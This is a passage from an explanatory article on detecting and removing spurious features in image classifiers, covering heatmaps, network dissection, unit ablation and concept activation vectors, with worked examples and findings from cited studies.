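# Finding and removing spurious features by inspecting what a neural network has learned

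## What a spurious feature is and why heatmaps do not settle the question

A spurious feature is something that appears alongside a class without being part of it, but that a trained machine learning model uses to predict the class. For instance, photographs of hummingbirds often include a bird feeder, and a neural network trained on them may come to treat the feeder as evidence for "hummingbird". A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of labelled examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Each example pairs a picture with a label but doesn't indicate which part of the picture matters, so a rule that relies on feeders can fit many of the examples as well as a rule that relies on birds.

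Researchers also use the terms shortcuts, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human speech but was reading his questioners' faces. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), even foundation models trained on large, varied datasets still learn features unrelated to the task.

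An auditor can look for such features with a heatmap, which marks the parts of one input that mattered for one output. Alternatively, the auditor can inspect what the network has learned to detect in general and switch off any detector that responds to feeders.

### Core, spurious and harmful features

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, call a feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to occur alongside the object without being part of it. They adopted this wording after an earlier version failed. They had first told paid online workers to call an attribute spurious if it could be removed without changing the label. The workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog with no visible limbs is still recognisable as a dog. That test measured whether the rest of the picture was enough to identify the animal, not whether limbs are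 part of a dog.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) distinguish correlated, spurious and harmful features, in order of seriousness. A feature, such as a feeder, is correlated with a class if it often appears in images with an object of that class but also appears in images without one. It becomes spurious when the classifier uses it as evidence for the class. It is harmful if it alone makes the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. They grant that people use context too, so a spurious feature is not necessarily harmful.

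They describe two forms of harm. In a spurious class extension, the classifier applies a class label to images that don't contain the class, such as labeling an empty feeder "hummingbird". In the other form, two classes share a feature. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often in the training pictures of fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". The feeder can cause both kinds of harm, because the classifiers also labeled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird".

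The data alone cannot show whether a feature is spurious, and papers define the term differently. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Far more objected to a correlation because it would fail on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was one a human would not use (53), and some gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang criticise the object-centred definition for leaving "relevant" undefined. Their example is a photograph of an angler holding a tench, from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs whose usual version has 1,000 classes. The angler counts as irrelevant only because "tench" is one of those classes and "angler" is not. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes a similar point about sorting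 waterbirds from landbirds. Water in the background is spurious if the task is to classify by the bird's own traits, but relevant if the task is to classify by habitat. Somebody therefore has to state the task before an audit can begin.

### Why a good test score can hide the fault

Developers normally hold back part of their data and measure accuracy on it. As Bell and Wang note, this rests on the assumption that the held-back samples come from the same distribution as the training samples, and a cue that accompanies a class in one set will then accompany it in the other. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures and part of one in another 15%. In the training set these feeders appear only in pictures of that class. A test set put together in the same way contains hummingbirds at feeders and no empty feeders, so using the feeder can only raise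 the score. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that monitoring test performance cannot reveal a class extension, and that people will probably notice it only after deployment. (A shared feature is easier to catch. Fountains are in the test set, and the wrong answers show up as errors, though the score gives no reason for them.)

A larger test set may not help. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that come from careless collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures, from correlations that exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time on water than other birds do, so even a perfectly representative sample would keep that correlation, and a model could still use it to score well.

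### Units, directions and class scores

A network processes an image in layers of units. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. In the convolutional networks common in image work, a unit is usually a channel, which applies one small pattern detector at every position and produces a grid of activations. The last layer before the output, called the penultimate layer, has 2,048 units in the ResNet-50 networks that both ImageNet studies used.

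The score for a class is a weighted sum of these units plus a constant:

f_k(x) = w_k1·φ_1(x) + w_k2·φ_2(x) + … + w_kD·φ_D(x) + b_k

Here φ_j(x) is the activation of unit j for image x, w_kj is the weight from that unit to class k, and b_k is the bias for class k. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Each product w_kj φ_j(x) is one unit's contribution to the score. Because the contributions add up, an auditor can remove one and know exactly how the score changes. This is not true of units in earlier layers, since later layers transform their output further.

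Units do not always match properties one to one. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, list the two usual complications: several units may respond to the same concept, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Many researchers therefore look for directions in a layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. A direction is a list of numbers h, one per unit, and the strength of the feature in an image x is h_1·a_1(x) + h_2·a_2(x) + …, where the a's are the units' activations. For example, a direction with 0.6 on one unit, 0.8 on another and zeros elsewhere gives a strength of 2.2 for an image that activates those two units at 1 and 2. A single unit is the direction with a 1 for that unit and zeros for the rest. The term "learned feature" covers both single units and directions that combine several.

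Now suppose that the score for "hummingbird" depends on just two learned features, each with activation 1 when its cue is present and 0 when it is absent:

score = 2.0 × bird shape + 3.0 × feeder − 1.0

Ablation means setting a feature to zero, or to its average value. With the feeder feature at zero, the scores change as follows.

| Photograph | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, no feeder | 1.0 | 1.0 |
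| Hummingbird at a feeder | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Empty feeder | 2.0 | −1.0 |

Before the ablation, the empty feeder scores 2.0 and beats a rival class at 1.5, which makes the feature harmful. Afterwards the empty feeder scores −1.0 and loses. The ablation also lowers the score of a real hummingbird at a feeder from 4.0 to 1.0, which still beats a rival at 0.5 but loses to one at 1.2. A hummingbird without a feeder would have lost to that second rival even before the ablation, so the network was already weak at recognising the bird, and the feeder had hidden this weakness.

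It also matters whether the feature is replaced with zero or with its average. If the feeder feature averages 0.15 over the hummingbird pictures, using that average instead of zero adds 0.45 to every image's hummingbird score. The bird at the feeder then scores 1.45 and beats the rival at 1.2, while the empty feeder stays low at −0.55. But the same increase moves every other picture towards "hummingbird" as well.

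Retraining a model without the spurious feature can make it less accurate. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a small example. The true target is y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, and the spurious feature is s = z_1 + αz_2. The only training example has z_1 = 1 and z_2 = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training yields the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the model gives z_1 a weight of 2 and z_2 a weight of 0. With s, it gives z_1 and s a weight of 1 each, and since s contains αz_2, the effective weight on z_2 is α. The correct weight is 2, so for any α between 0 and 4, the model that uses s makes smaller errors on z_2. Real networks are much more complex than this example, but Khani and Liang also report that, in photographs of celebrities, removing hair colour as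 a cue for lipstick made the model less robust to another cue, earrings.

### What a heatmap shows and what it leaves open

A heatmap shows where the pixels that matter to a network's output are in an image, by colouring each pixel according to its importance. Some methods compute importance from the gradient of the class score, others by altering parts of the image, and others by passing the score backwards through the layers. If the map for "hummingbird" highlights the feeder, the auditor has good reason to check whether the network relies on feeders to recognise hummingbirds.

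A heatmap often does not show which property of the marked region the network used. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heatmap for a woodpecker, the northern flicker, that marks the black eye and the red stripe on the head. The network could have used colour, shape or both. The paper also shows three faces that a network sorted into different age groups. The heatmap marks the eye region on all three, although by the paper's analysis the network relied on large irises for the child and on heavy wrinkles for the oldest person. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows an astronaut on the moon whom a network labelled "shovel". A heatmap does not explain this label, but the paper's analysis of learned concepts traces it to "dirt" and to "ski pants", the sort of clothing people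 wear to clear snow.

Part of the reason is that a heatmap combines many signals. In a convolutional network, as *Visual-TCAV* (2024) notes, several channels may activate in the same region while detecting different patterns. Singla and Feizi draw a separate map for each unit, which is sometimes enough to identify what the unit detects. For one of their units, the map covers the ground and not the water or the sky. For another, it covers both a cougar and some wires, so the map doesn't show whether the unit detects cougars, which would make it core for that class, or wires, which would make it spurious. To find out, Singla and Feizi altered the image step by step to raise the unit's activation, a procedure they call a feature attack. The altered image indicated that the unit detects wires. The procedure works best on a robust model, one trained on adversarially altered inputs, because in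 an ordinary model the same steps tend to produce noise that means nothing to a person.

The other gap is that each heatmap covers only one image. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, describes heatmaps as inherently local, whereas a link between a concept and an internal feature holds for the whole network. An auditor can draw a hundred heatmaps of hummingbirds at feeders and still not know what the network does with a feeder with no bird, unless they have already thought to test one. An auditor who has found a unit that responds to feeders can sort a whole image collection by its activation and see what else activates it and which classes rely on it.

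Heatmaps cannot show some cues as a distinct region. Pahde and colleagues mention slight shifts of colour or brightness between medical scanners, and cues that overlap the object itself. Feature-level inspection has less of an advantage here, since Singla and Feizi warn that their own method may miss signals that neither heatmaps nor feature attacks can make visible. Heatmaps can also make people overconfident. In a user study by Achtibat and colleagues, people who saw one popular kind did no better than chance at telling whether a black border had influenced a prediction, yet reported the highest confidence of any group. People who look at five pictures and name what they have in common can also be wrong about the model. Fel and colleagues caution that concepts which make sense to people are not necessarily the ones a model uses, so an audit has to do more than find a plausible name for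 a feature.

### The three steps of an audit

*Reveal to Revise* (2023) and Pahde and colleagues both describe a four-stage cycle in which the auditor reveals a weakness, identifies the artefact behind it, revises the model and evaluates it again. The work falls into three steps: finding candidate features, judging which are spurious, and removing those and checking the result.

Finding candidates mostly means ranking unit-class pairs, because 2,048 units and 1,000 classes make about two million of them. Singla and Feizi rank the units for a class by average activation times weight, which can put a strong but occasional cue far down the list. In the hummingbird example, a feeder feature with an average activation of 0.15 would score 0.45, while a bird shape present in every picture would score 2.0. Neuhaus and colleagues instead look for directions along which the contributions vary most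 within a class, which suits cues that appear in only some of the pictures.

People have to judge whether a feature is spurious for a particular class. Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that responded to faint white watermark lettering on ImageNet's photographs of safes. The network used the same channel for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, which are valid evidence of what the image shows.

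Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, on a photograph of a safe. The channels had contributed to the prediction but not decided it, since the network had other evidence for the safe. They warn that deleting such channels outright could harm classes that use them properly, and suggest correcting only the affected class. In the penultimate layer, this can be done by setting the weight from the feeder feature to "hummingbird" to zero, which leaves the feature in place for every other class. Checking the result then requires two sets of images. Ordinary test images show how much accuracy the change loses, and images that contain the cue without the object, such as the real photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues collected, show whether the network still classifies an empty feeder as a hummingbird.

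## Matching single units to labelled concepts: network dissection

Network dissection labels the units of an image network with concepts from a fixed list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017). They ran a trained network on a large set of photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, then checked whether the places where a unit responded most strongly coincided with one of the outlined concepts. A unit that responds strongly to lamps and little else gets the label "lamp". An auditor can then read a list of words instead of looking through pictures for hundreds of units.

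### How a unit gets its label

The photographs come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most concepts have masks marking the exact pixels that show them, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Objects have an average of 491 example images each, and scenes have 38.

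For each unit k, the procedure has four steps.

1. Run every image x through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Choose a threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across all images. Each unit has its own threshold, so weak and strong units mark about the same share of the data.
3. Enlarge the unit's coarse grid of activations to the size of the concept masks by interpolating between neighbouring values, and mark every pixel that reaches T_k. The marked pixels form the unit's mask, M_k(x).
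4. Compare M_k(x) with the mask L_c(x) of every concept c.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which divides the pixels that two masks share by the pixels that at least one of them covers:

IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums run over the whole image set before the division. Suppose the set had just three images and the concept was "lamp".

| Image | Pixels the unit marks | Lamp pixels | Overlap | Union |
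|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on a desk | 60 | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Bright window, no lamp | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Dim lamp that the unit misses | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 110 | 180 | 40 | 250 |

The IoU is 40/250, or 0.16. Marking the window and missing the dim lamp both lower it. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04, and they label it with only the highest-scoring concept. To compare networks, they count how many different concepts a layer's detectors cover. They report that other cut-offs change the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

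### Detectors by layer and architecture

AlexNet, an early convolutional network, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer. In a version trained to recognise scenes, 81 of these units passed the cut-off for object detectors, and together they detected 40 different objects.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) extended the study in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, where they also had online workers judge the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The workers first confirmed which units had a valid description written by a person, then voted on whether the automatic label for each of those units fitted the image patches that activated it most strongly.

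| Convolutional layer | Units with a confirmed description | Colour units | Texture units | Object units | Automatic labels that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 71% |

The remaining units matched parts, materials or scenes. In later layers, more units match objects and fewer match colours. The automatic labels also improve, although in the fifth layer the descriptions written by people still did better, at 91%. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and an auditor who trusted the label would look for the wrong cue.

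In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues dissected VGG-16, a deeper network trained on 365 kinds of scene. They used a segmentation model instead of hand-drawn masks and marked 1% of positions for each unit instead of 0.5%. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer kinds of object (28) but more parts (25).

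Zhou and colleagues found the largest number of distinct concepts in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concede that this count may favour large networks, and VGG comes first when the count is divided by the number of units. The training task also matters. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, and a network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors.

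### The rotation test

Labelling single units makes sense only if they match concepts better than other directions in a layer's activation space do. Earlier research had found no difference between single units and random combinations of units. If that were right, an auditor could find some concept in almost any direction, and the labels would reveal little about how the network had organised what it learned.

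Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A rotation replaces every unit with a mixture of units and loses no information. With two units a and b, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

r_1 = 0.71a + 0.71b
r_2 = 0.71b − 0.71a

If unit a responds to snow and unit b to lamps, r_1 responds to both. The next layer can still recover a as 0.71r_1 − 0.71r_2, so the network can make exactly the same predictions as before. After a random rotation of all 256 units, the layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors. Larger rotations removed more detectors.

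Single units are therefore a privileged basis, at least compared with random directions. The test doesn't compare them with directions chosen on purpose, such as the concept activation vectors in the next section. The test also supports using a score rather than judging from a few pictures. Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction whose strongest image patches made it look like a consistent head detector, but its IoU over the whole image set was lower than that of the best single unit.

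In the same experiment, Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's upper layers on top of the rotated units and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% with the original units. A network can therefore work about equally well when few of its units match a labelled concept. Ordinary training choices can also reduce the number of matches. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each layer's activations, took AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. An auditor therefore can't treat a short list of detectors as evidence that a network has few spurious features.

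### Reading the labels as an auditor

The labels become useful for an audit when combined with the class weights. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier for 40 human actions on the last-layer units of a ResNet, so that each action's score was a weighted sum of units. For each photograph, they ranked the units by weight times activation and read the labels of the top ones. These were person, tree, river and water for a photograph classified as "fishing", and person, arm, plate and potted plant for one classified as "gardening". The ranking also helped explain errors. When the classifier mislabelled a gardening scene as "cutting vegetables", one of the high-ranking units was a table detector that had responded to the ground.

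An auditor would do this for all the pictures of a class and look for labels that don't belong to the class. A river accompanies fishing without being part of it, so the auditor would next collect pictures of people standing by rivers without a fishing rod and see how the classifier labels them. The plate in the gardening picture is more ambiguous. The unit may respond to plates, or to something round for which "plate" was the nearest available label. To find out, the auditor has to look at the images that activate the unit most strongly.

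A network can also learn to detect objects that nobody labelled in training. Unit 150 of the scene-trained VGG-16 responds to aeroplanes, though the training data had only scene labels such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway". If the network relied heavily on that unit to recognise hangars, an auditor would want to test it on images of empty hangars.

### What happens when units are removed

A unit's overlap with a concept is a correlation. In AlexNet and VGG-16, several layers lie between the last convolutional layer and the class scores, so a unit in that layer could match "snow" perfectly without any class depending on it. Researchers have tested for such dependence by ablating units.

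Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test data. They compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for hummingbirds and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit active only for hummingbirds has a selectivity of 1. If a network relied mainly on selective units, removing them would do the most damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of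 the early layers; the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, selective units were again no more important than the rest. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may mislead, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features.

Their measure of damage covered all classes together, which can hide large losses in single classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from a scene-trained AlexNet. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall"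 by 50 points. Removing randomly rotated directions did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing real units, which suggests that these drops are not due only to chance variation among the 365 classes.

In one of their examples, a unit in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet responded to trade signs on a white background, and removing it made the network worse at recognising "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". The ablation shows that the "ambulance" class depends on the lettering, but the auditor has to decide whether the lettering is part of an ambulance or merely accompanies it.

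The labels also carry some information about what the units do. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, from a unit's overlap with each concept, which class's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. On two networks not used to train the model, its predictions were correct for 38.67% of units.

Groups of units have larger effects than single units. Bau and colleagues (2020) ranked the units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the class "ski resort". The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then measured how well the network separated ski resorts from all other scenes, a test on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

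| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern held for the other scenes, where removing each class's own top 20 units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. The units were ranked on training images and accuracy was measured on held-out ones to avoid inflating the result.

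An auditor should therefore measure the effects of ablation class by class and remove units in groups as well as singly, since several units may carry the same cue and compensate when one is removed. Even so, a network may rely on a cue that has no dedicated unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. Reducing selectivity generally did little harm to the networks' performance and sometimes improved it.

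### How much of a network gets a name

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the evidence for concepts in single units is much weaker than it looks. The best examples in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 30%, and the paper gives no reason for a cut-off as low as 4%. Even in ResNet, which had the most distinct detectors, only a small fraction of units pass that cut-off. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while as many as 37 units share the label "airplane".

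A cut-off as low as 4% is defensible. A unit that marked 0.5% of pixels at random would have an expected IoU of no more than about 0.5% with any concept, so 4% is at least eight times chance. For a concept that fills 10% of the pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% can reach an IoU of only 5%, even if every pixel it marks is correct. A unit with a modest IoU can also be a useful detector. The aeroplane unit in VGG-16 had an IoU of 9.0%, but a simple threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

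Freiesleben's point about coverage is harder to answer. The main difficulty is the units that match no concept, since any of them might respond to a spurious cue. It matters little that most concepts lack a unit, because a network that classifies scenes doesn't need most of the concepts in Broden. In the 2020 study, the units that matched concepts best were important to many classes, while units important to one class or none matched less well. One would therefore expect a cue that affects only one class, such as a feeder for "hummingbird", to be found in a poorly matched unit.

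Freiesleben also holds that a unit represents a concept only if removing the unit removes the concept's role in the prediction. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm. The ski-resort results suggest otherwise, although Bau and colleagues chose those 20 units by the damage they caused, not by their labels. They did choose units by label in an experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches, where removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" reduced the tree pixels by 53.3% and left other objects unchanged. The label did pick out units that produce trees, but nearly half of the tree pixels remained. Switching off every unit labelled "feeder" in a classifier could likewise leave part of the cue in place.

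### Polysemantic units and missing concepts

Network dissection assigns each unit one label, which hides polysemantic units. Freiesleben reproduces a well-known example from Olah and colleagues, a unit whose artificially optimised images seem to show cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Dissection found similar cases: one GoogLeNet unit responds to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets.

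Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, of which 700 fall on flowers and 150 on feeders, and the image set contains 2,000 flower pixels and 1,500 feeder pixels. Its IoU is 700/2,300, or 0.30, for "flower" and 150/2,350, or 0.06, for "feeder". Both pass the cut-off, but the published label would be "flower", so a hummingbird class that used this unit would not appear to rely on feeders. An auditor can reduce this risk by listing every concept above the cut-off. Even then, ablating the unit would remove the response to flowers along with the response to feeders. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers, are meant to separate such mixtures into single features.

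The high threshold also hides weaker responses. Zhou and colleagues describe two units that match paintings and horses at the usual 0.5% setting. When they lowered the threshold so that the units marked more pixels, the best match for both became the colour brown. The label describes only a unit's strongest responses, but weaker ones also affect the class scores. A horse class might therefore get some of its evidence from brown walls, which the label "horse" would not reveal.

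The fixed list of concepts is probably the most serious limit for finding spurious features. A unit that responds to something outside Broden gets a low score or a misleading label, however consistent its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of the corner of a room, which is hard to name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is so specific that a unit detecting it would overlap poorly with "chair". Spurious cues are often oddities of a particular collection, such as a watermark or a hospital tag, so a general-purpose list is unlikely to include them. Someone could add masks for hospital tags, but only after suspecting that the tags were a problem. Zhou and colleagues also note that the method cannot identify a group of units that jointly represent a concept.

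Newer methods name units without hand-drawn masks, usually with the help of a model trained to match pictures with text. With *CLIP dissect*, the user chooses a set of images and lists the possible names in a text file, one concept per line. Its ready-made lists hold 3,000, 10,000 or 20,000 common English words, compared with Broden's 1,197 concepts. Adding a concept takes seconds, whereas drawing a new set of masks could take weeks. SemanticLens, a 2025 tool discussed again in the case reports, also lets users search a network's units by text description. The names still come from a correlation, so they need the same class-by-class ablations as Broden's labels. They are also still limited to the concepts on the list. A cue like "hospital tag" is unlikely to appear among common single words, so the user has to think of it first.

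## Testing a suspected cue with concept activation vectors

An auditor who already suspects a cue can test it without looking for a matching unit or drawing masks. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this with a few dozen example pictures. The auditor uses the pictures to find the direction in a layer's activation space that corresponds to the cue, called a concept activation vector (CAV), then measures whether a step in that direction raises the score of a class. This procedure, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), requires no retraining of the network, and the cue doesn't have to be one of the network's classes or appear in its training data.

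### From example pictures to a score

To test whether a network relies on feeders to recognise hummingbirds, the auditor would take four steps.

1. Collect a set of pictures that show feeders and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The boundary between them is a flat surface in activation space, and the CAV is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the feeder pictures.
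4. For each hummingbird picture, compute how fast the "hummingbird" score rises as the layer's activations move a tiny step along the CAV.

The rate in the last step is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the list of activations for picture x, and h_k is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class k. The gradient ∇h_k has one number per unit, which gives the change in the score as that unit's activation increases. The CAV, scaled to length 1, is v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive derivative:

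TCAV score = (pictures of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all pictures of class k)

Suppose the layer has just two units, and the auditor fits two CAVs with the same feeder pictures but different random pictures.

| Hummingbird picture | Gradient | S(x) with CAV (0.60, 0.80) | S(x) with CAV (0.55, 0.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
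| 4 | (0.5, −0.35) | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5 | (−0.5, −0.1) | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A score near 1 means more "feeder" would raise the hummingbird score in almost every picture, and a score near 0 means more "feeder" would lower it in almost every picture. A score near 0.5 means the effect has no consistent direction. The size of the derivative doesn't affect the score, so with the first CAV, picture 4 contributes as much as picture 2. The derivative describes only a very small step, so it can't replace a test on photographs of empty feeders.

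Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that a single CAV in the penultimate layer can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1. The gradient there is the class's weight vector w_k, which is the same for every picture, so the derivative along the CAV v always equals w_k · v. An auditor working at this layer learns more from the value of w_k · v than from the TCAV score.

### The significance test

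Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new set of random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, the concept "dotted" got a high score for the class "zebra", but it failed this test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept for zebras.

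A small effect can pass the test. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs would pass easily. The test also varies only the random pictures, so if all the feeder pictures happen to show green gardens, all 500 CAVs will partly encode gardens, and the result may be significant for that reason.

Sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV is a useful way to check what the CAV represents. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" CAV, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. An auditor could sort garden pictures by similarity to a feeder CAV and see whether the top ones contain feeders.

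### A check against known cues

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on them. For one network the caption always named the class, and for the others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had learned to recognise the object, and if accuracy dropped, the network had relied on the caption.

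For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, accuracy on images without captions rose with the share of random captions in training, and so did the TCAV score for the object. The comparison is encouraging, but Kim and colleagues plot it for only two classes and four networks.

They also showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the object and the caption were. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right. This is further evidence against relying on heatmaps alone, but it isn't quite a fair comparison with TCAV because the workers weren't asked to interpret TCAV scores.

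On ordinary ImageNet networks, where the features the network relies on aren't known in advance, the method found several plausible spurious features. The concept "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, which fits earlier findings that images optimised for that class show an arm holding the weight. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, which supported this result.

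### Scores that change from run to run

In the table above, the derivative for picture 4 is so close to zero that a slightly different CAV reverses its sign, which moves the score from 0.8 to 0.6. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied this problem in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, using images, text, tabular data and models that combine images with text. They found that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

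The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off. If a picture's true derivative is zero, its estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, however precisely the auditor estimates the CAV. Averaging over s independent runs does reduce the variance, by a factor of s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with modest random sets for a stable score, but one large random set for a stable CAV. A stable CAV matters when an auditor removes a cue by projecting out its CAV, as a later section describes.

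Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α · S(x)) over the pictures of the class

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the derivative is zero. The number α sets how steeply it rises, and a very large α gives the original TCAV score. With α = 10, the two CAVs in the table give 0.71 and 0.68 instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

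Schnoor and colleagues derive two choices of α, each adjusted for how uncertain a picture's derivative is. The first gives the same average as the multi-run method with about a third less variance, if the derivatives are normally distributed across CAVs. The second gives the probability that the derivative is truly positive. Both use all the examples to fit a single CAV, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting them among many runs. In tests on bird photographs, smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts. Its main benefit is repeatability, and it probably won't uncover cues that the original score would miss.

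The choice of linear classifier also affects the variance. Aslam and colleagues compared CAVs from a support vector machine, which depends mostly on the examples nearest the boundary, with a simpler CAV, the difference between the average activations of the two sets. The simpler CAV gave a lower average standard deviation in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. For a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma, it fell from 0.268 to 0.111.

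### Layers that disagree

Repeating the test in another layer can reverse the result. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Elements, a set of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes in which they controlled what defined each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" seemed to raise the score in one layer and lower it in another. Both layers encoded crosses, since linear classifiers could detect them with over 93% accuracy.

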